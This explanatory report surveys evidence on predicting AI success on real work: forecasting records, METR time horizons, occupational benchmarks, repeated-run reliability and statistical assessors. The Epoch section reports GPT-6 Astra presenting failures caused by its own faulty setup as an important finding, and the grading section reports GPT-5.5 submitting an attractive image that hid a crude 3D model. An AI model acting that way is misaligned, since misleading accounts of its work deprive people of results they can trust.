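Frank and others, cited by Lund and colleagues, checked exposure ratings against unemployment. They found that no single measure predicted unemployment risk well and that some measures were negatively correlated with each other. A combination of five explained about 30 percent of the variation between occupations. Even a perfect prediction of unemployment would not show that AI does the work acceptably, because employers also cut jobs when demand falls or when they wrongly believe AI can replace people.

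The most relevant test is to give AI the tasks and grade the results. When researchers first did this with freelance projects for the Remote Labor Index in 2025, AI agents completed only 2.5 percent acceptably. This is consistent with the finding that language models with additional software could speed up about half of all tasks, because a tool can help with many steps of a project that it can't finish alone.

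### What specialists know about their own field

The raters in the exposure studies knew more about AI than about most of the jobs. *SciPredict*, published in April 2026, provides evidence on experts who know their field better than they know AI. Specialists wrote 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. One question was whether white-faced capuchin monkeys would be more or less tolerant of each other at food than brown capuchins, and better or worse at opening puzzle boxes. Another was how many decibels an optical device's output would drift in 16 minutes.

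Fifteen AI models and a separate group of specialists predicted the results of experiments. The researchers chose experiments published after March 2025 and turned off web search so that the models couldn't look up the answers. They matched each specialist to questions in their own subfield. Both the models and the specialists rated each question from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that nobody could answer it without running the experiment and 5 meant that it was very feasible to answer by reasoning.

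The specialists answered about 20 percent of the questions correctly, and the models between 14 and 26 percent. The specialists were better at judging which of their answers to trust. They were right on about 5 percent of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80 percent of those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20 percent whatever feasibility rating they gave, but it rose with the specialists' ratings.

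The specialists could separate questions that they and the models were likely to get right from questions that both would get wrong. *SciPredict* calls this good calibration, but it is discrimination, because ratings from 1 to 5 are not probabilities.

They probably managed this because they understood what each answer depended on. A specialist can recognize that one result follows from established principles, while another depends on a detail of the apparatus that the question doesn't mention. Missing information hinders both people and AI. Office staff have the same kind of knowledge about their own work. An experienced grants officer knows whether the application form contains everything needed to decide if a charity is eligible or whether staff usually have to phone and ask, which an AI expert can't tell from reading "check eligibility" in a list of tasks.

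The specialists judged whether a question could be answered, not whether an AI system would answer it. Nobody compared their ratings with those of AI researchers or ordinary staff, so the result favours domain experts' ratings over the models' own, but not over other people's. Few questions can have been rated most feasible. If the specialists were right on 80 percent of those and at least 5 percent of the rest, an overall accuracy of 20 percent means that at most a fifth of the questions got the top rating.

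Part of the pattern may come from the format of the questions. The models did best on multiple-choice questions and worst when they had to give a number. They also did worse on the multiple-choice questions when the options were removed. If the specialists rated the numerical questions as less feasible, their ratings would have tracked the models' accuracy partly for that reason. An organization could apply a rule like "be wary of exact numbers" without consulting a specialist.

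Most office work also differs from predicting new scientific results. In *SciPredict*, nearly everyone got most questions wrong because the information needed to answer them wasn't available. In Google DeepMind's picture puzzles, all the information was visible, but the models sometimes failed anyway. A specialist who checks whether a file contains enough information to decide a case will catch the first kind of failure but miss the second.

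### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

An organization that rejects a proposal because AI isn't good enough has to decide when to reconsider it, which requires some idea of how fast AI is improving. In recent years most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

The earliest large set of scored forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Some were experts in these fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

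| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic subjects | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |
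| Average | 24.6 percent | 9.7 percent |

If these figures are scored as four yes-or-no predictions, the experts get a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. But the four results aren't independent, because faster-than-expected AI progress in general would make all of them more likely. Each group may therefore have made one mistake rather than four.

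The experts' lead on AI doesn't establish that they were better forecasters. Over all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. For example, superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A tendency to expect rapid progress in their own fields would explain why the experts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

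Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did no better than extending the trend. Members of the public did much worse than either group.

More recent forecasts were wrong in a similar way. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which Todd takes part.

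The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that included a question about METR's time horizon. An 80 percent time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system completes 80 percent of the time. The best system's was 1.5 hours when a round of the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Before the round closed three weeks later, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new model, which was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the experts' forecast.

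| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd 32 percent | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
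| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4 percent | 5.7 percent |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical error was larger than the table shows. He says he was wrong partly because he wasn't sure in early 2025 whether the recent acceleration would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misread how test scores rise. When AI is steadily improving, a jump from 2 to 4 percent may represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20, so someone who expects the same number of points each year will forecast too low.

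The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) came closer, giving a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. That forecast may have been reasonable for 2040, but it gave little warning that a solution would come within a year or so.

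### When forecasters did well

Some forecasts over shorter periods were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with results at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest error was on a test of cybersecurity skills, where the forecast was also too low, by 20 percentage points.

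Todd was more optimistic than most of his panel, but in August 2025 he predicted a lower score than the FrontierMath forecast, and for a date a year later. Two well-informed groups can therefore give very different forecasts for the same test, and an organization that consults only one won't see the disagreement.

Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI advances rapidly to superhuman abilities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes about 16 to 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, as Todd was grading some of his own forecasts, but all three reported incorrect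 predictions as well as correct ones.

It is also unclear which group will forecast best from now on. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037. The superforecasters, who had been the most cautious about AI in 2022, had become more optimistic than the experts. Even people who follow AI closely and often revise their forecasts can find them outdated within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster writes that a mid-January prediction about time horizons clearly looked too cautious by early March.

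An organization that rejects AI for a task risks sticking with that decision for too long. Gans's abstention trap, in which users never retry a task that AI once failed, does more harm when AI improves faster than managers expect. A department that shelved a proposal in April 2026 to wait for the end-of-year figures would have been relying on a forecast that was nearly obsolete by May. Retesting the task on a schedule, perhaps every few months, makes the department less dependent on forecasts.

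### Progress on tests and usefulness at work

Experts underestimated how well AI would do on tests. But those who forecast the result of METR's first developer trial expected AI to save developers a lot of time, and it slowed them down. These errors can occur together because the first forecasts were about AI's performance on tests and the second were about how long developers take to do their work with AI.

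Forecasts about an AI benchmark are usually about the best score any system will reach by a certain date. Thousands of people are trying to raise that score, and only one of them has to succeed. The benchmark also comes with complete instructions and a way to score the answers. But a workplace has one system, often not the newest, and its staff have to supply the background information and check the output themselves.

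Under the formula for time saved, an expert can underestimate an AI system and still overestimate how much time it will save. Suppose an expert expects a system to succeed on 60 percent of a team's tasks, and expects prompting and checking to take 10 percent as long as the work itself. The expected saving is 50 percent. In practice, the system succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks, but prompting and checking take half as long as the work. The actual saving is 30 percent, which is 20 percentage points lower than the expert expected, even though the success rate is 20 points higher.

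Expert surveys suggest that people recognize this gap when a question draws attention to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, it was 2116. A 69-year gap seems very long, and Sarma and colleagues note that wording changes alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. Still, the researchers evidently saw a large difference between AI being able to do the work and organizations having it do the work.

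There is much less evidence that experts overestimate AI's usefulness than that they underestimate its progress. It comes mainly from one trial, which used early-2025 tools in conditions that favoured people over AI. Forecasters were too pessimistic about some outcomes outside the laboratory, underestimating how much people would use AI at work and how much customers would pay for it. But use and revenue don't show that a typical project is worth its cost, because organizations also pay for tools that disappoint them.

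A manager can lower the risk of the second error by getting separate estimates from different people instead of one expert's overall judgement. People who follow AI closely can better estimate how often a current system will succeed, and staff who do the work know how long it takes by hand. Neither group necessarily knows how long checking will take, but the organization can find out before buying anything by timing staff as they check a few finished examples.

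## Measured success on real work tasks

Researchers have graded AI agents on more than two thousand tasks drawn from or modelled on real jobs. A manager can look up how often a system succeeded on similar work, but these averages don't show whether it can do a particular new task. To predict that, the manager needs a feature that can be observed beforehand and correlates with success, such as how long the task takes a person, how hard people find it, or how complete the instructions are.

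### Task length and the time horizon

Researchers have studied task length the most. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. Its main version is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, while the expert forecasts used 80 percent. The task set that METR used until mid-2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The AI agent attempts each task six times.

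METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where α is higher for more capable systems and β is the drop in the log odds each time the task doubles in length. At the 50 percent horizon both sides are zero. At 80 percent the odds are 4 to 1, so the right-hand side has to equal ln 4, and the task must be shorter by (ln 4)/β doublings. The gap between the two horizons therefore depends on how steeply success falls with length.

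*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. The two horizons are about two and a half doublings apart, which makes β about 0.56. On the same curve, GPT-5's 95 percent horizon is under four minutes and its 99 percent horizon is about half a minute. A department whose break-even point is 95 percent could therefore have used GPT-5 only for very short tasks.

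These last two numbers are extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis gives another reason for caution. They allowed for a curved relationship between human time and AI difficulty, which improved predictions of results not used in the fitting. Across 26 AI systems, difficulty rose with human time overall but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon falls in that range, where a small error in the success rate moves the horizon by many minutes. Many office tasks also take 2 to 30 minutes, and if they resemble METR's software tasks in this respect, their length is almost no help in predicting which ones AI will perform reliably.

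Knowing a task's length also leaves most of the uncertainty about whether a model will complete it. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only the length would predict a 50 percent chance of success on each task and get a Brier score of 0.25. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third, a forecaster who knew its success rate on each task would score about 0.08. Trying each task once would provide much of that information, since the chance of success on the next try would be 83 percent after a success and 17 percent after a failure.

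An organization that wants to use these figures has to measure task length as METR does. The professionals METR timed had little background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task would take a capable new recruit two hours. An experienced official might do it in 20 minutes. METR also doesn't add up repeated work. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so 500 grant applications at five minutes each count as a five-minute task.

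### Horizons in 2026

By May 2026 the best 80 percent horizon had risen to 3.1 hours, more than seven times GPT-5's. At the same time, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. The model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above" Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results.

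Later that month, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

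A likely reason is that developers can most easily train a model by trial and reward where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A manager can therefore look at a second feature of a task, which is whether a program could check the result. Tests with automatic scoring can also make AI look better than it is in ordinary work, because they leave out everything a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders assessed the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

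### Paid projects and occupational tasks

Other tests are based on the jobs people do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) compares three of them. OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. APEX-Agents covers three well-paid professions. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork.

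| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 480 in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 240 projects, mostly design, video and other visual work |
| Source | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for AI | Real commissions |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
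| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the task needs |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI model checks for required facts | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74 percent | 30 percent | 4 percent |

The test with the shortest tasks has the middle score, so length does not explain the order.

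GDPval's score is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the AI's work to a professional's or called it a tie. OpenAI's models rose from 12.4 percent with GPT-4o to 38.8 percent with GPT-5 and 70.9 percent with GPT-5.2, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*. The best score in that issue's table, from a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, combined 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. These percentages do not measure reliability. A second professional of equal skill would score only 57 percent, assuming the same share of ties. The AI's work can also be usable even when it loses a comparison, or contain a serious mistake even when it wins.

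Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The best agent at the test's launch, less than eight months earlier, scored 2.5 percent (6 projects). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5 at 16.1 percent and the total value of the projects at $144,000. Part of the rise comes from a better setup. Early agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out.

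Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech used a lower pass mark in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). AI models did more than 3,000 text-based tasks adapted from the O\*NET database of occupations, and people who work in those occupations made over 17,000 judgements of whether the results were good enough to use. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the share that passed rose from about 50 percent in mid-2024 to about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

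Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work are much smaller but use a stricter standard. Hong reported that all six models tested in November 2026, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of it. The October round shows the kinds of mistakes that kept models below the standard. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's house style. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required picking up a pattern from examples or using judgement.

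### Why similar tests give different success rates

In Epoch's October results, the leading models averaged 65 percent on the grading criteria. Their success rate was zero if success means work that Epoch would have accepted from an employee without revision. Comparing two tests therefore requires checking whether each score counts criteria met, tasks finished or wins against a person.

The choice of tasks matters as much. APEX-Agents includes tasks that were revised to make them harder for AI models, which lowers scores. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Removing the task makes sense for tracking progress, but the score now leaves out a success that an organization would want to know about. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a test of 206 tasks in *Evaluating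 Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They deliberately skipped government and real estate in favour of fields such as chip design, where they expect the best models to be most valuable, so a public agency would learn little from the average score.

Even a new version of the same test can change the ranking. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks to AI developers, has extended GDPval and lists scores on both versions.

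| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6 percent | 65.3 percent |
| Opus 5 | 85.6 percent | 62.9 percent |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 percent | 61.8 percent |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5 percent | 58.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 percent | 57.8 percent |

Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the original tasks and the highest on the extended ones. The developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks, or the extended tasks may require abilities that the original ones didn't. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is true, but either way a score of 86 percent on public tasks poorly predicts how a model will do on slightly different ones.

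AI and human graders can also disagree. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human graders' overall pass rate for four older models. On newer models, its pass rates were far too high: it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models almost as people did, so it discriminated well between models but was badly calibrated. One reason for the inflated pass rates is that a proper check requires opening the files in professional software, which AI agents do poorly. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. A grader or busy client who looked only at the picture would have missed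 this.

### Difficulty for people

People's sense of difficulty would be the most convenient predictor, since staff already have it. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2024) tested this predictor on several generations of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, using addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and tasks that involved transforming information. The models made more errors on items that people consider harder, so their sense of difficulty had predictive value. But the models made errors at every level of difficulty, including the lowest. Later versions also declined fewer questions and gave wrong answers instead, many of which human checkers accepted.

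Later studies differ by field on whether tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI. ChatGPT 3.5's errors in school mathematics were unrelated to how many adults failed each problem, while one open model's accuracy on questions about everyday causes closely followed people's. In METR's software tasks, the time a person needs tracks AI difficulty well over the full range, from seconds to many hours. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long the freelancer had taken, success rates were the same or slightly higher for the longer projects. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

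How long a task takes is also different from how hard it is. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so a task that half the professionals fail can still count as short. A freelance project may include many hours of production work that is tedious but not hard. The average-length project among the Remote Labor Index's public examples is a custom arrangement of "Singing in the Rain", which took 30 hours.

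The result for freelance work rests on few successes, 38 for the best model and far fewer for the rest. Each group of projects contains only a handful of them, so a modest decline in success rate as projects get longer could go unnoticed. A decline as steep as the one in METR's data would be harder to miss.

### Repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often fail on a task they have already solved. Researchers have since found how large this effect is and what it depends on.

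Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave models 32 attempts at each of 100 tasks that involve typing commands to a computer. GLM-5.2, a strong open model, succeeded on 72.8 percent of single attempts and solved 92 percent of the tasks at least once. Of the 27 percentage points of failure, 8 came from tasks it never solved and 19 from tasks it solved at least once, so about 70 percent of its failures were due to reliability rather than capability. Retrying helps only if someone can recognize a correct attempt. When GLM-5.2 had to choose among 32 attempts by a smaller model, it chose a correct one on 64.6 percent of tasks, although 85 percent had at least one correct attempt.

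The pattern was different for a stronger model on a narrower set of tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. It passed 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once. Three of its five failures were therefore on the one task it never solved, and it passed at least 18 tasks in all three runs. An organization could avoid most of these failures by assigning that kind of task to people.

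*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) studied longer and more specialized work. The agents had to find a published scientific model, work out how to operate it, and use it on one of four tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. The researchers tested 432 configurations, varying the instructions, the size of the AI model, the time limit (5 to 20 minutes) and two other settings, and ran each configuration five times on every task. In 42 percent of cases, the same configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others. The time limit accounts for some of this, since an agent that ran out of time counted as not finishing.

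Scores varied as well. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46 percent of the variation, and repeating the same configuration produced the other 54 percent. With k runs, the share of variation in the average score that reflects the configuration is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the share for a single run. With ρ at 0.46, five runs raise it to 81 percent, which is why about five are enough to tell configurations apart. They are not enough to establish that one configuration is reliable. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of independent runs will succeed five times in a row about a third of the time.

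The amount of information the researchers gave the agent, which ranged from the task alone to a full recipe, had the largest influence on its score. On all three tasks where the scientific model was better than the AI's own answers, information mattered more than the size of the AI model. More information also reduced cost and made the agents' estimates of their own scores more accurate. With Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model, the time limit mattered even more. Epoch's finding about clearly defined tasks also suggests that information matters. Before any trial, a manager can check whether staff can write down everything the task requires, which may be a better guide than how long the task takes.

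The fourth task, an astronomy quiz, shows that a model's test score can be a poor predictor of how an agent built on it will perform. The AI models scored 97 percent on average when they answered the questions directly. As agents, they could also use a specialist astronomy model that scored only 67 percent. They used it in 99.8 percent of runs, and their average fell to 69 percent.

### Uneven or predictable

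These measurements support two views of how well a task's features predict whether AI will succeed at it. The first is that performance changes gradually, declining as tasks get longer and rising at every length with each new model, so a manager can estimate the success rate on a new task from its length. METR's data fit this view well in software, and Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern in text-based office work, with an even gentler decline as tasks get longer. The second view is that performance is too uneven for such estimates to be of much use. The best evidence for this is the Remote Labor Index, along with the finding that GPT-5 is certain to succeed at some two-hour tasks and certain to fail at others.

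The disagreement is partly about which tasks to count. Mertens and colleagues included only tasks that a model can do in text, while most of the Remote Labor Index is visual or audio work, where AI is weaker. Excluding the kinds of work where AI is weaker makes a curve look smoother. The two sides also describe different quantities, since averages over hundreds of tasks can change smoothly while individual tasks jump from failure to success. Random gaps in what an AI knows would similarly produce a steady average error and frequent surprises.

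Progress is broad but uneven. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra overtook Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index of general capability, by 166 points to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx overall, but Kan and colleagues rate it as poor at software engineering. An organization that switches to the new overall leader could therefore get worse results on the kind of work it cares about.

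For someone judging a single proposal, the evidence favours the uneven view across different kinds of work and the smooth view within one kind. Task length helps predict success when the candidates are all programming tasks that take from minutes to days. When the candidates are a chatbot, a set of floor plans and a legal memo, the kind of output, the completeness of the instructions and the ease of checking are probably better predictors. None of these studies measured how much those features improve predictions when combined, but statistical models trained to predict success could.

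### How quickly results go out of date

METR's earlier data showed horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated slightly faster growth, about tenfold a year, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If horizons double every four months and success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, the best available model's success rate on a given software task will rise from 50 percent to 80 percent in about 10 months and reach 95 percent after about 21.

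The first of these figures matches what happened. In August 2025, GPT-5 completed half of tasks that were 2 hours 17 minutes long. Nine months later, a new model completed 80 percent of even longer tasks. No such check exists for 95 percent reliability, the level at which many organizations could stop reviewing the work.

Success rates on other kinds of work have risen at different speeds. On the three-to-four-hour office tasks, the rate rose from 50 to 65 percent in about 15 months, whereas at METR's pace it would have reached nearly 90 percent. The best score on the Remote Labor Index grew sixfold in under eight months, although five in six projects still failed. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an Epoch researcher's attempt to automate his own job in early 2026. The AI failed every task, but he forecast that by the end of the decade it would no longer do so.

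A result from six months ago is therefore weak evidence that AI still can't do a task, particularly in software, though it is better evidence that AI can do one if the organization uses the same model and setup. Published tests may also lag behind the models on sale. METR, for example, needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation and skips some releases. An organization with its own graded tasks can test new models sooner. Kryukov and Petrov published their results for Fable 5.1 the day after its release, and all 63 runs cost $75 in total.

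## Statistical models that predict success task by task

Knowing a task's length still leaves much uncertainty about whether an AI system will complete it. A statistical model can combine length with other features, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs, to estimate the probability of success on each task. Researchers call such a model an *assessor*.

To build an assessor, a statistical model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed at a task, researchers run the system on many tasks with known answers and record its successes and failures. They describe each task with a set of numbers and fit the assessor to relate those numbers to success. The assessor can then estimate the probability of success on a new task before the system attempts it. Its accuracy depends heavily on how closely the new task resembles the old ones, so researchers test assessors both on new questions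 from the tests used for fitting and on other tests. Results on tests not used for fitting are more relevant to an organization because its own work is rarely much like a published test.

### One ability and one difficulty

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, is the simplest approach. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, β. The probability of success is

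p = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)),

which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. *CWE-bench* (2026) applies this formula to AI agents' results on 250 computer-security tasks. On the task of median difficulty, it predicts success rates of 77, 61 and 42 percent for three tiers of agents. On a task two units harder, the same formula gives 31, 17 and 9 percent.

The formula gives an agent with more ability a better chance at every task, so agents rank in the same order however hard the task is. A single ability score therefore can't represent an agent that is better than another at some kinds of task and worse at others. For example, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which is based on item response theory, but does worse at software engineering. The formula also gives an agent the same chance on any two tasks of equal difficulty, even if one involves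 a floor plan and the other a legal memo.

The basic formula also can't predict success on a task that no system has attempted, because it calculates a task's difficulty from the results of earlier attempts. The ADeLe Team, who developed a rival method, object that the scale depends on which models and tests are in the sample, and these change every few months.

### Rating what a task demands

The rival method, ADeLe, starts from ratings of the tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Some rate how much a question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning or of knowledge in various fields. Others rate how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions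 from 20 published tests, and its ratings agreed well with those of a five-person panel (correlations of 0.75 to 0.94).

A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. Someone using a single overall score would have predicted success, because the model's average ability, 2.25, is well above the average demand, 1.25.

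The researchers fitted a separate assessor to each of 15 language models, using only the 19 numbers for each question. They compared these assessors with two others that worked from the question's text. One used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words, and the other was a small Llama model trained to predict success. The table gives AUROC followed by *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate across groups of similar predictions. An error of 0.04 is a gap of four percentage points.

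| What the assessor had to predict | Rated demands | Embeddings | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tests | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, an assessor can be well calibrated by predicting the model's average success rate for every question. Good calibration is much harder on unfamiliar tests, where the average may be quite different, so the four-point error there is more impressive. The demand ratings also kept most of their ability to separate successes from failures, while the embeddings lost theirs.

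Predictions were less accurate for some of the strongest models. On unfamiliar tests, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues think this is largely because the tests contained too few very hard questions, so strong models seldom failed. Nature published the study in April 2026, but Zhou and colleagues had collected their results by early 2025, so it covers none of today's leading models. Those models would fail even fewer of the questions, which would give an assessor fewer of the failures it needs to learn from.

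Microsoft's article *ADeLe* puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at about 88 percent for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to be the AUROC for familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. If so, it does not mean that 88 percent of the method's predictions are right.

### Similar cases are harder to tell apart

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a framework for comparing assessors, found much weaker results. It paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors based on the text of the question. After being fitted on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, most assessors did little better than guessing on new questions from the same test. The best had an AUROC of about 0.7. Results were worse on a separate set of reasoning problems.

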